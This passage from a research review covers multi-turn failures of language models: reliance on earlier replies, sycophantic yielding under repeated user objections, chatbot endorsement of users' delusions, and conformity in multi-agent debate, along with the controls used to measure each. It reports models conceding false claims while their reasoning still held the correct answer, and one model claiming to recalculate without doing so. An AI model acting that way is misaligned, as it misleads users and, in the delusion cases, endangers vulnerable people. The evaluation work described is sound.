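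#### Relying on the replies instead of the video

A further test suggests how the replies cause harm. The researchers greyed out the frames containing the evidence for the answer and, separately, the same number of other frames. If a model relies on the evidence, losing it should lower accuracy more than losing the other frames.

Losing the evidence lowered seven models' scores by an extra 15.0 points on average when the question and clues were in one paragraph. The extra drop was only 5.7 points in conversation, but it rose to 13.7 when the models' earlier replies were removed. The models had been relying more on what they had already written and less on the video. An earlier reply may correctly describe what a frame showed, so relying on it isn't always a mistake. But when the reply is wrong, the model is less likely to detect that the video contradicts it.

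The reasoning model o3 relied on the evidence almost as much in conversation as in a single message, and it kept 94% of its single-message accuracy, more than any other model. In the text tasks of Laban and colleagues, it kept only 64%. Reasoning may protect a model better when the model can check its answer against evidence that was available from the start, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

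### When earlier replies help

Neutralization lowered scores on Python functions by .133 on average, with losses in four of the five models. Li and colleagues did not test why. An earlier draft of a program often contains work worth keeping, and a model that can't see its draft has to start again. Recent models also lose little on programming tasks in conversation, so neutralization may have few failures to fix and many correct answers that it could spoil.

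DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model whose average score fell, dropping by .149, while the other four gained about .071 on average. DeepSeek may make better use of its earlier work than the other models do.

A model may also react badly to the filler. In the video experiment, replacing Kimi-VL-A3B's replies with "Noted." cut its accuracy from 20.8% to 7.9%, while deleting them raised it to 27.1%. The model copied the filler, answering "Noted." to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions. Repeating the same one-word reply in a conversation gives a model a strong pattern to continue, so a bad result with filler doesn't prove that the original replies were useful. For DeepSeek V3.2, deleting or masking the replies would help to show whether the original replies were useful or the filler was harmful.

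Earlier replies can also help a model remember an important detail. In one of the Chinese-language tasks that Ye and colleagues designed, the user mentions in the second turn that there is cat hair all over the couch. After more than forty turns on other subjects, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. In tasks like this, the models' own replies helped them remember the early detail. A reply that mentions the cat repeats the information, and may state it more plainly than the user did.

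The same repetition is harmful when the detail changes. In another task, the user sets a monthly price of 99, changes it to 79, then to 129, and then back to 99. Every reply that states a price leaves another figure in the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did well at remembering early details, sometimes reported a price that the user had already replaced. Removing the replies improved results on such tasks but made little difference to premature action.

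### Testing the replies in one conversation

Someone with a failed conversation can run the same comparison by preparing three versions of its history. One keeps the model's original replies, another replaces each with a short neutral phrase, and the third replaces each with unrelated prose of the same length. The user's messages stay the same in all three, and the model writes its final reply several times for each version.

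Replies to the edited versions must be compared with new replies to the original history, not with the reply that first caused concern. If the model does equally well with the original history, the failure was probably chance. If it does better with both edited versions, something in the earlier replies was misleading it. If only the short version helps, length is the more likely cause.

If the result is worse, the model may have copied the filler, which is easy to see in its answer. Or the user may have referred to something that only the old replies contained, for example by asking for a shorter version of the second suggestion. In that case, it is better to keep the reply the user referred to and edit the others one at a time, running an unedited replay for each edit.

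## Giving way to the user over several turns

A model may abandon a correct answer because a user keeps objecting to it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with the other party at the expense of accuracy. But a model can also change its answer because the user made a good argument, in which case it should, or because the answer was unstable and would have changed if the user had simply asked again.

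### How concessions can accumulate

In an invented conversation, a user insists that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. The model replies that a wire loop in the road detects metal. After the user objects three times, the model grants that heavier vehicles may be easier to detect. The user concludes that weight matters after all and asks why the model denied it. To keep its position, the model now has to qualify what it just said, and agreeing would be a small step from there.

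The user's objections and the model's concession both stay in the transcript. As with self-conditioning, a text in which the assistant has started to give way is likely to continue with more of the same. The degradation therefore has a social cause, the user's objections, as well as a cause in the model's own text.

Training can reward agreement with the user because people tend to prefer it. In data that Anthropic had collected, a reply's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it, according to an earlier analysis described in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In a separate test of 17 models over several turns, training on preferences increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it.

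### Tests with many objections

An early test, *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), found steep losses of accuracy in three small models. It asked multiple-choice questions and followed each with up to seven scripted challenges. With challenges like "are you sure?", Llama 3.1 8B scored 32% after one, 9% after three and 4% after seven. Guessing among the ten options would have scored 10%. An instruction not to agree with statements just because the user made them did not help.

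The test had no condition that repeated the question neutrally, so some of these answers might have changed anyway. After a single follow-up, Claude Haiku changed up to 50% of its wrong first answers and about 10% of its correct ones. A model that is unsure of its answer would behave like this even without a tendency to please the user.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in much longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who confidently believes something false and is never persuaded. At each turn it read the tested model's last reply, chose one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion or common knowledge, and wrote a one-sentence challenge. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth, which the paper calls collapse.

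The table covers 100 questions that contain a false assumption. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25. The other columns, calculated from the published totals, give the percentage that collapsed in each later period, among those that had not collapsed before it.

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 25 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
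|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 27 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 34 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 52 | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 86 | 43 | 25 | 0 |

The high totals by turn 25 don't show that pressure builds up, because a conversation ends at its first collapse and the total can only rise. A model with a constant 5% chance of yielding to each of 24 challenges would collapse in 71% of conversations (1 − 0.95²⁴) without any build-up. In all four models, the risk of collapse was lower after turn 10 than just before it. This drop doesn't rule out build-up, because the conversations that last longest are probably about facts on which the model is least likely to yield.

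The content of the challenges mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user and in 20% of those with a fixed script from an older test. Weaker replies followed 44% of emotional appeals and 22% of plain disagreements. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's replies were already weakening. *FIGS* (2026) describes these conversations as near-continuous cross-examination, which few real users would keep up for 25 turns.

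Four of the collapsing models wrote out reasoning that the researchers could read, and it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the kind of question. In one conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning at turn 12 described agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. This is hard to explain as forgetting or as persuasion by a good argument, although written reasoning is not a complete record of what produced a reply.

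Models resisted better when the false belief was a stereotype about a group of people. Between 20% and 62% of these conversations with the four commercial models collapsed by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject stereotypes but not to defend ordinary facts against a persistent user.

### Whether an earlier answer helps the model resist

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested whether five models that reason about images would defend a right answer they had already given. They used questions that each model answered correctly without pressure, and put the user's wrong claim either in the same message as the question or in a second message after the model had answered. They call the second version "multi-turn", but it contains only one objection.

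The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the user's wrong one, averaged over the five models.

| How the user put the wrong answer | With the question | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| As a plain statement | 58 | 52 |
| With a claim of authority | 45 | 35 |
| As what other people think | 40 | 41 |
| As a personal belief | 30 | 33 |
| With strong confidence | 24 | 24 |

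Authority had more effect than social consensus when the claim came with the question, and less when the claim came afterwards. This reversal is statistically clear in the pooled results but does not hold for every model. Authority had more effect than consensus on GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash in both versions, while the order changed sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The plain statement had the most effect in both versions, so a claim can sway a model without any display of status or confidence.

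An extra turn increased yielding in some models and reduced it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rate rose from 40% to 51% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 17% to 24%, but Grok 4.2's fell from 37% to 11%. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, yielding rose in three models when the claim came second, whereas it generally fell on the other kinds of question. There was no neutral request to reconsider for comparison, which would have been especially useful for yes-or-no questions, where any changed answer matches the user's.

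Fabricated evidence can also have opposite effects in single-turn and multi-turn conversations. In the medical conversations in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), several fake sources raised the rate of yielding from 2.0% to 3.1% in a single turn, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% over several turns. Perhaps a model that has already answered treats a specific false source as something to check.

### Controls for a changed answer

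To find out why a model changed its answer, researchers keep the conversation the same up to the user's objection and replace only the objection. Each replacement tests a different explanation.

| Replacement for the objection | What a change of answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| A neutral request to answer again | The answer was unstable |
| "Are you sure?", with no reason or alternative | An expression of doubt is enough |
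| A wrong argument for a wrong answer | The model follows poor reasons |
| A correct argument for the right answer | The model can update when it should |
| The same claim in a document or from another person | The claim has an effect without the user's backing |

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran the neutral control on eleven leading models. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and kept everything else the same, including the final request for an answer. The effect of the objection is the difference between how often the models changed their answers with it and without it. Subtracting the neutral rate matters because models change some answers whenever they are asked again, as the next section shows for debates between agents.

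One set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 of its first answers and kept that verdict in the neutral replay. When the user said, fairly confidently, that it was wrong, the model changed its verdict. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures whether the model changes its verdict, not whether the verdict is correct.

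#### Doubt and a stated opinion

Across the ten models compared, the ranking by how much each gave way to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking by how much each gave way to doubt alone. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points more than the neutral control, but a mild challenge with no opinion moved them by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the challenge.

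An older benchmark, SycEval, did not separate the timing of an objection from whether it named an alternative answer. It reported that models yield more to objections made before they answer than to objections made after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the two weakest kinds of late objection did not. In their tests of small open-weight models, naming an answer increased agreement with the user by 14 to 49 points. When both early and late objections named an answer, three of five comparisons reversed, and the models yielded more to the late objections.

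Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of pressure work differently inside a model. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose factual questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong after the user stated a false one. They then looked at attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, and copied the output of individual heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If copying a head's output restored the correct answer, that head had helped to cause the error.

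In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the end of the prompt around layer 12, before the model selected an answer from layer 17 on. A small group of early attention heads carried this signal. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion, though in two other models the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user stated the opinion in a second turn. When the user asked "Are you sure?" instead, only four were the same, and several of the others appeared to suppress the original correct answer.

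All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none of the tests used a long conversation. The tests suggest how a single opinion from the user affects the model's answer, but they can't show whether the effects of ten objections accumulate.

#### Unstable answers

Pressure has more effect on answers that were already uncertain, so instability still matters after the neutral control is subtracted. Huang and Zhang measured uncertainty by asking each moral question 21 times in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on the ten questions where its first answers were most divided, and by 17.5 points on those where all 21 agreed. But so many questions had unanimous answers that these questions contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

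The transcript may also contain an answer that the model rarely gives. When Huang and Zhang started from such an answer, most models tended to return to their usual one almost regardless of what the user said. Someone who sees only that conversation could easily mistake this for deference. Asking the original question several times in fresh conversations would show which answer the model usually gives.

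#### Corrections

The rate at which a model changes its answers includes both good corrections and cases where it gives way to the user. *FIGS* makes this criticism of SycEval, which labels any change as sycophancy. Huang and Zhang avoided the problem by using arithmetic questions, where they could check whether the model had moved towards the correct answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when the user objected. It showed working in 15% of its replies to the neutral control and in 70 to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one case it said it was recalculating but showed no working and gave a new wrong value.

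An earlier reply can also help a model hold its position. When Sonnet 4.6's previous answer contained a full correct calculation, objections moved it by 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the answer gave only the result and verdict. A calculation with an error also made the model less likely to abandon its wrong answer under bare challenges. The benefit of a correct calculation was not clear on a fresh set of problems, so a long explanation does not reliably keep a model from giving way.

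### The same claim from someone else

If a model changes its answer to please the user, the same claim should have less effect when it comes from someone else. Shapira and colleagues found that credible outside sources had more effect than the user. But when the claim came without support, the models followed the user more often than a neutral third party. That difference is the clearest sign in their results that models give a claim more weight because it comes from the user.

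Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. In one condition the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both. The researchers had checked that the models understood who the audience was, so this is evidence against the idea that models agree only when the user will see the answer. It doesn't rule out that training instilled a habit of agreeing whoever the audience is.

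Moving a claim into a document or a tool's output can change both its author and the channel through which a model receives it. In a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents received the same false finding either as a tool's output or as prose attributed to someone. They deferred to the prose in 77 to 89% of eligible cases and to the tool in 8 to 83%. The attribution and the channel changed together, so either could explain the difference. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found tool results particularly persuasive, and a user's report of the same result was nearly as persuasive for most models.

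The choice of question also matters, because a user may know something the model doesn't. *Pander Score* (2026) therefore uses claims about the world on which a user is unlikely to have new evidence. A patient's account of their own symptoms would be a poor test, because a model should usually accept it.

A model that rarely gives way to the user may also rarely accept suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and those from credible sources 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Prompts against sycophancy lowered the rates for both users and credible sources. In open-weight models, removing a tiny set of internal weights that support sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. A fix for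 sycophancy therefore needs testing with correct arguments as well as wrong ones.

### Long personal conversations

Some people have reported delusions and serious psychological harm after long, intimate conversations with chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the transcripts of 18 such people. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, and had newer models reply to each user message. The history always came from the original chat, so a tested model's earlier replies never affected its later ones.

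An automatic judge checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing a delusion, claiming to have feelings, and discouraging self-harm. Behaviours in the "delusional" category appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's, and 86.2% of the original replies, many of which were also by GPT-4o. Some of the gap between the original replies and the others is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected conversations in which the original chatbot behaved badly.

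To vary the depth, they put up to 400 of the preceding messages back in front of the same stretch of conversation. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. But a longer history also contains more replies in which the original chatbot had endorsed the delusion or neglected the danger. The researchers therefore fitted a formula with separate terms for depth and precedent:

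chance of the behaviour = a + b × (extra messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour ÷ 0.1)

Here a is the starting level, b is the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies with the behaviour stays the same, and c is the effect of that share being 10 points higher after the same number of messages. The estimate of b was about 6 points for expressions of affection or a special bond, about 4 points for delusional behaviour, and about −4 points for discouragement of harm. For the flattery and praise that the researchers class as sycophancy, b was not distinguishable from zero.

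So depth has an effect beyond the share of earlier bad replies, but the formula does not isolate length. If 40% of the replies endorse a delusion, doubling the history doubles the number of endorsements and adds more of the user's own statements of the belief. Padding the conversation with unrelated messages would separate length from this content. The earlier replies also came from other models, so the test shows how a model continues a conversation in which another model's replies appear under its own "assistant" label.

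### How much of the yielding is social

The neutral controls show that an objection can change an answer that would otherwise have stayed the same. On the moral questions, this effect ranged from almost nothing for Claude Opus 5 to 38 points for GPT-5 mini. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues show that part of the effect comes from the claim itself and would occur if the claim came from another source. The rest cannot be divided into fixed shares for pressure and instability, because the same objection has a much larger effect on an uncertain answer.

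The evidence is weaker for long conversations. In many of the collapses in the 25-turn test, the model's reasoning still stated the correct position while its reply conceded, which makes a social explanation plausible. But the test did not include a run with 24 neutral requests, so its collapse rates can't be read as rates of yielding to social pressure. It also did not include a run that removed the model's concessions but kept the user's objections, so it did not measure how much earlier concessions contributed to the collapses.

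Researchers can make both comparisons by editing a saved transcript. The first version keeps the model's replies and replaces every objection with a neutral request to answer again. The second keeps the objections and replaces each softened reply with the model's original, firm answer. If the model gives way in the first version, either its answer was unstable or its own concessions were enough to change it. If the model keeps its answer in the second version but gives way in several reruns of the unedited conversation, its concessions helped move it towards the user's view.

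## Whether peers cause the changes of answer in agent debates

Agents in a debate often change their answers after reading what the others wrote. The others' messages may not have caused these changes, since Hu and Qu found that models also change some answers when they only have to double-check. To measure the peers' effect, researchers compare the debate with a no-peer control, in which the same agents answer again without seeing any peer's message.

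### The debate procedure and its early promise

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, use the standard procedure. Each agent first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. In the next round, every agent receives the question, its own last response and the other agents' responses, with instructions to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. After a set number of rounds, the answer most agents hold becomes the group's answer.

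Researchers hoped that agents would catch each other's mistakes, point out overlooked details and offset individual biases. They reported better results in early experiments on arithmetic, strategic reasoning and translation.

Voting without debate can produce some of that gain. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A debate therefore has to beat a vote on the agents' first answers, not just a single agent.

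### Losses in mixed groups

Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The groups debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote, in percent, before and after debate.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
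|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
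| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of these 21 comparisons, and in many groups it fell further with each round. In the first three rows, the stronger model had the majority. When two copies of GPT-4o mini debated with a weaker model, they lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Losses were clearer when two copies of Llama debated with Mistral, ranging from 6.8 to 8.2 points. A loss doesn't require a weaker partner, since three copies of Mistral lost 9.2 points on general knowledge.

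More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. A prompt that promised a reward only for correct answers did not reliably help.

The experiment can't establish that social pressure caused this, although it looks that way. Between the first and last votes, the agents read their peers' messages and also answered the question again, and either step could have changed their answers. An answer that only one agent gives may be one that its model rarely produces, in which case the agent would probably change it on a second attempt even without reading its peers' messages.

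### Asking again without the peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. Five copies of GPT-4o independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions at temperature zero. They disagreed on 1,048 questions. The researchers have second-round answers from all five for 1,040 of these, which gives 5,200 agent-question pairs.

The researchers then asked each agent the question again in three separate requests. Each request included the agent's first answer, without its reasoning, and ended with the same instruction to reconsider.

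| What the request added | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.98% |
| The four peers' answers | 46.85% |
| The four peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

More than a third of the answers changed even when there were no peers. This rate is high partly because the sample contains only questions on which copies of the same model had disagreed, so the model was often unsure.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, including those on which all the agents agreed, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A no-peer control therefore has to use the same instruction as the debate.

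### Three measures of peer influence

Estimates of peer influence from the same experiment vary widely with the counting method. The simplest measure is the share of answers that changed after agents saw their peers' answers, which was 46.85%. This figure includes answers that would have changed even if the agents had not seen them.

Subtracting the rate without peers leaves 9.87 percentage points. Hao and colleagues prefer a third measure, strict conformity, which covers only the 3,277 answers that stayed the same without peers. Of these, 960 (29.3%) changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw the peers' answers.

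The published counts show how the last two figures fit together.

| | Changed with peers' answers | Kept with peers' answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 1,342 | 581 | 1,923 |
| Kept without peers | 1,094 | 2,183 | 3,277 |
| Total | 2,436 | 2,764 | 5,200 |

The 1,094 answers that changed only with peers consist of the 960 adoptions and 134 changes to an answer that no peer had given. Another 581 answers changed only without peers. Subtracting these leaves 513, or 9.87% of the 5,200 pairs, which hides changes that cancel out. The 29.3% figure avoids this, but it is a share of only the answers that stayed the same on the first re-ask. The 960 adoptions are 18.5% of all 5,200 pairs.

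### Why one re-ask is a noisy test

Hao and colleagues note that their measure can miss an adoption when an unstable answer happens to change in the no-peer request. The measure can also count an adoption that didn't happen, because an unstable answer may stay the same in that request and then change by chance when the model sees its peers' answers.

An invented example shows how large this error could be. In it, peers have no influence, 74% of answers change half the time when the model is asked again, and the rest never change. Asking again without peers changes 37% of all answers and leaves 63% unchanged. Of those 63 percentage points, 37 are unstable answers that happened not to change. Half of these, or 18.5 points, change in the next request. That is 29% of the previously unchanged answers, almost exactly the rate in the experiment. The example assumes that each new answer matches one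 that a peer gave, which is likely when the peers are copies of the same model.

Peers did have some influence in the real experiment. If they had none, answers would have changed about as often whether or not the agents saw their peers' answers, and the 581 and 1,094 in the table would have been about equal. But the example shows that instability could account for much of the 29.3%.

To measure this directly, the researchers could re-ask the 3,277 apparently stable agents a second time, without peers, and measure what share switched to an answer that a peer had given. Subtracting that share from 29.3% would give the increase caused by seeing the peers' answers. Several more repeats would also distinguish firm answers from those that had stayed the same by chance.

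### Corrections, new errors and the vote

Switching to the group's answer can be good or bad. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that consensus alone cannot show that agents deliberated. But on questions with fixed answers, they count a switch to an answer with more support among the other agents as "responsiveness". Hao and colleagues might count the same switch as conformity. When the right answer is known, researchers can at least check whether the switch helped.

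| Type of change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Stable until it saw the peers' reasoning, then adopted a peer's answer | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsidering without peers produced 275 more corrections than new errors. The adoptions in the second row produced only 54 more corrections than new errors, and those in the third row produced 20 more new errors than corrections.

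Among the agents whose first answer was wrong and stable, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the four peer answers shown to agents that had started with a wrong answer. The agents ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the peer answers was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

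The group's decision matters more than individual agents' changes of answer. The next table covers all 4,900 questions, including those the agents agreed on from the start.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering without peers | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
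| Vote after seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full debate scored about a point higher than the first vote, but so did reconsidering without the peers' reasoning. Adding that reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

On the disputed questions, individual agents were more accurate after reading their peers' reasoning (45.87%) than after reconsidering alone (42.17%). This gain does not necessarily help the group, because an agent that switches from a wrong answer to the correct majority answer raises the average accuracy without changing the outcome of the vote.

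### Differences between models

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. The last column gives the share of stable answers that changed to a peer's answer. For the two new models, this share was calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Changed without peers | Changed with peers' answers in view, after staying stable alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.91% | 22% |
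| GPT-4o | 36.98% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.07% | 39% |

For Qwen3-Plus, the measures of peer influence give opposite results. When it saw its peers' answers, 47.83% of its own changed, so by subtraction the peers reduced the rate of change by 26 points. But by the conditional measure, they changed 39% of its stable answers. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing other answers may limit how much this very unstable model varies. Its 39% is the least reliable of the three rates, because many of the answers that stayed the same when the model was re-asked once probably did so by chance.

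The DeepSeek model was much steadier. Its five copies disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, so a debate between them had little to settle.

### Reasoning about unrelated problems as a control

Peers' messages also make the context longer, which may do harm whatever their content. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to control for this in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the debate, each agent received the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In a second condition, called self-correction, each agent received only its own previous answer. In a third, it received reasoning about unrelated problems from the same test.

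The mathematics test puts unusually large numbers into school problems, and the exam questions come from subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one agent's first answer and of the team's vote after three rounds.

| Test and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
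| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's accuracy in mathematics more than doubled with debate, but self-correction did slightly better with less than a third of the tokens. Debate scored below self-correction in every row of the table, though Llama's differences are small enough to be chance. On the exam questions, Qwen scored six points lower with debate than with self-correction at a temperature of 0.4, but when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%.

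The unrelated reasoning is meant to work like a placebo, adding text without helping with the problem. An ideal placebo would differ from the peers' messages only in relevance, but this one differs in other ways. It is coherent reasoning, so it may show an agent a useful calculation or a good way to set out an answer, but it could also distract the agent or lead it to work on the wrong problem. In mathematics, Qwen scored 2.2 points higher with the unrelated reasoning than with self-correction, while Ministral scored 17 points lower.

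The difference between debate and this control therefore mixes several effects. The unrelated reasoning could make debate look worse than it is by helping the model, or better by distracting it. It was also shorter than the debate, and Qwen read about 11,100 tokens per mathematics problem with it, compared with 15,800 in debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest random tokens or shuffled sentences as a stricter control. But meaningless text can have effects of its own, as blank space did in Liu's tests, so neutral prose of the same length would probably be better.

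### Three explanations for the losses

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to three failures. In "sycophantic conformity", agents adopt the majority's answer without checking it. In "contextual fragility", the peers' reasoning disrupts an agent that was right. In "consensus collapse", the vote discards a correct answer that at least one agent gave. The controls support some of these explanations better than others.

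The evidence for conformity is a majority-adoption rate of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on the exam questions. This rate seems to include every agent whose answer matched the majority of its peers, even if it had held that answer from the start. Captions in the paper's appendix define the rate this way for other teams. Before any exchange, 87.2% of Qwen's agents already agreed with their team's most common answer, so an 85.5% match afterwards doesn't show that agents changed their answers to match their peers. Agreement in the final round is a fairer comparison. It was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction, so peers did make the agents' answers more alike, but only by about eight percentage points.

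In the one case of severe fragility, an agent running Ministral that had a correct answer to a mathematics problem lost it in the last round of debate 70.0% of the time. The team's accuracy fell from 27.7% before the debate to 20.7% after it, while self-correction raised accuracy to 48.3%. Of the problems that self-correction solved and debate did not, 56% had a correct majority before the debate. Something in the peers' messages, or in the amount of text, clearly did harm here. For Qwen, the corresponding loss of correct answers in mathematics was 6.9% in debate and 6.2% in self-correction, so peers did not cause most of it.

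Ministral's results on the exam questions show how cut-off replies can look like the effect of peer influence. With replies limited to 350 tokens, debate scored 40.7% and self-correction 67.0%. Reading their peers' reasoning led the agents to write longer replies, and by the third round 82.2% of debate replies hit the limit before giving a usable answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens shrank the gap from 26.3 points to 3.3.

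The voting loss is the difference between how often at least one agent was right and how often the vote was right. It reached 32.3 points for Ministral in mathematics, where some agent was right on 53.0% of the problems and the vote on 20.7%. After self-correction, the loss was about 19 points, so debate made it worse. On the exam questions, the opposite happened:

| Model | At least one agent right, debate | At least one agent right, self-correction | Lost in the vote, debate | Lost in the vote, self-correction |
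|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 87.7% | 13.7 points | 21.0 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.0% | 88.0% | 19.0 points | 22.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 89.3% | 24.3 points | 41.7 points |

The vote lost fewer correct answers after debate because fewer remained. Debate had already eliminated many of the correct answers that only a few agents gave. Some of those agents may have been guessing, since when ten agents choose among four options, at least one will often be right by luck. A large voting loss therefore doesn't mean that the agents had worked out the answer, or that a better voting rule could have selected it.

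### Errors that agents come to share

A vote is useful only if the agents make different mistakes, and debate makes their mistakes more alike. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with teams of three identical agents running Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. In their control, the agents answered the same number of times without seeing each other's responses.

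After three rounds, the debate vote was 1.2 points more accurate than the first vote for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points for Llama, which could be chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than in the control, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

The researchers express this loss of variety as a number of independent voters:

independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

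Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' results. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated, which gives the team three independent voters, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, which gives it only one. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so their final agreement was little better evidence than one agent's answer. The control had the equivalent of 1.70 to 2.10.

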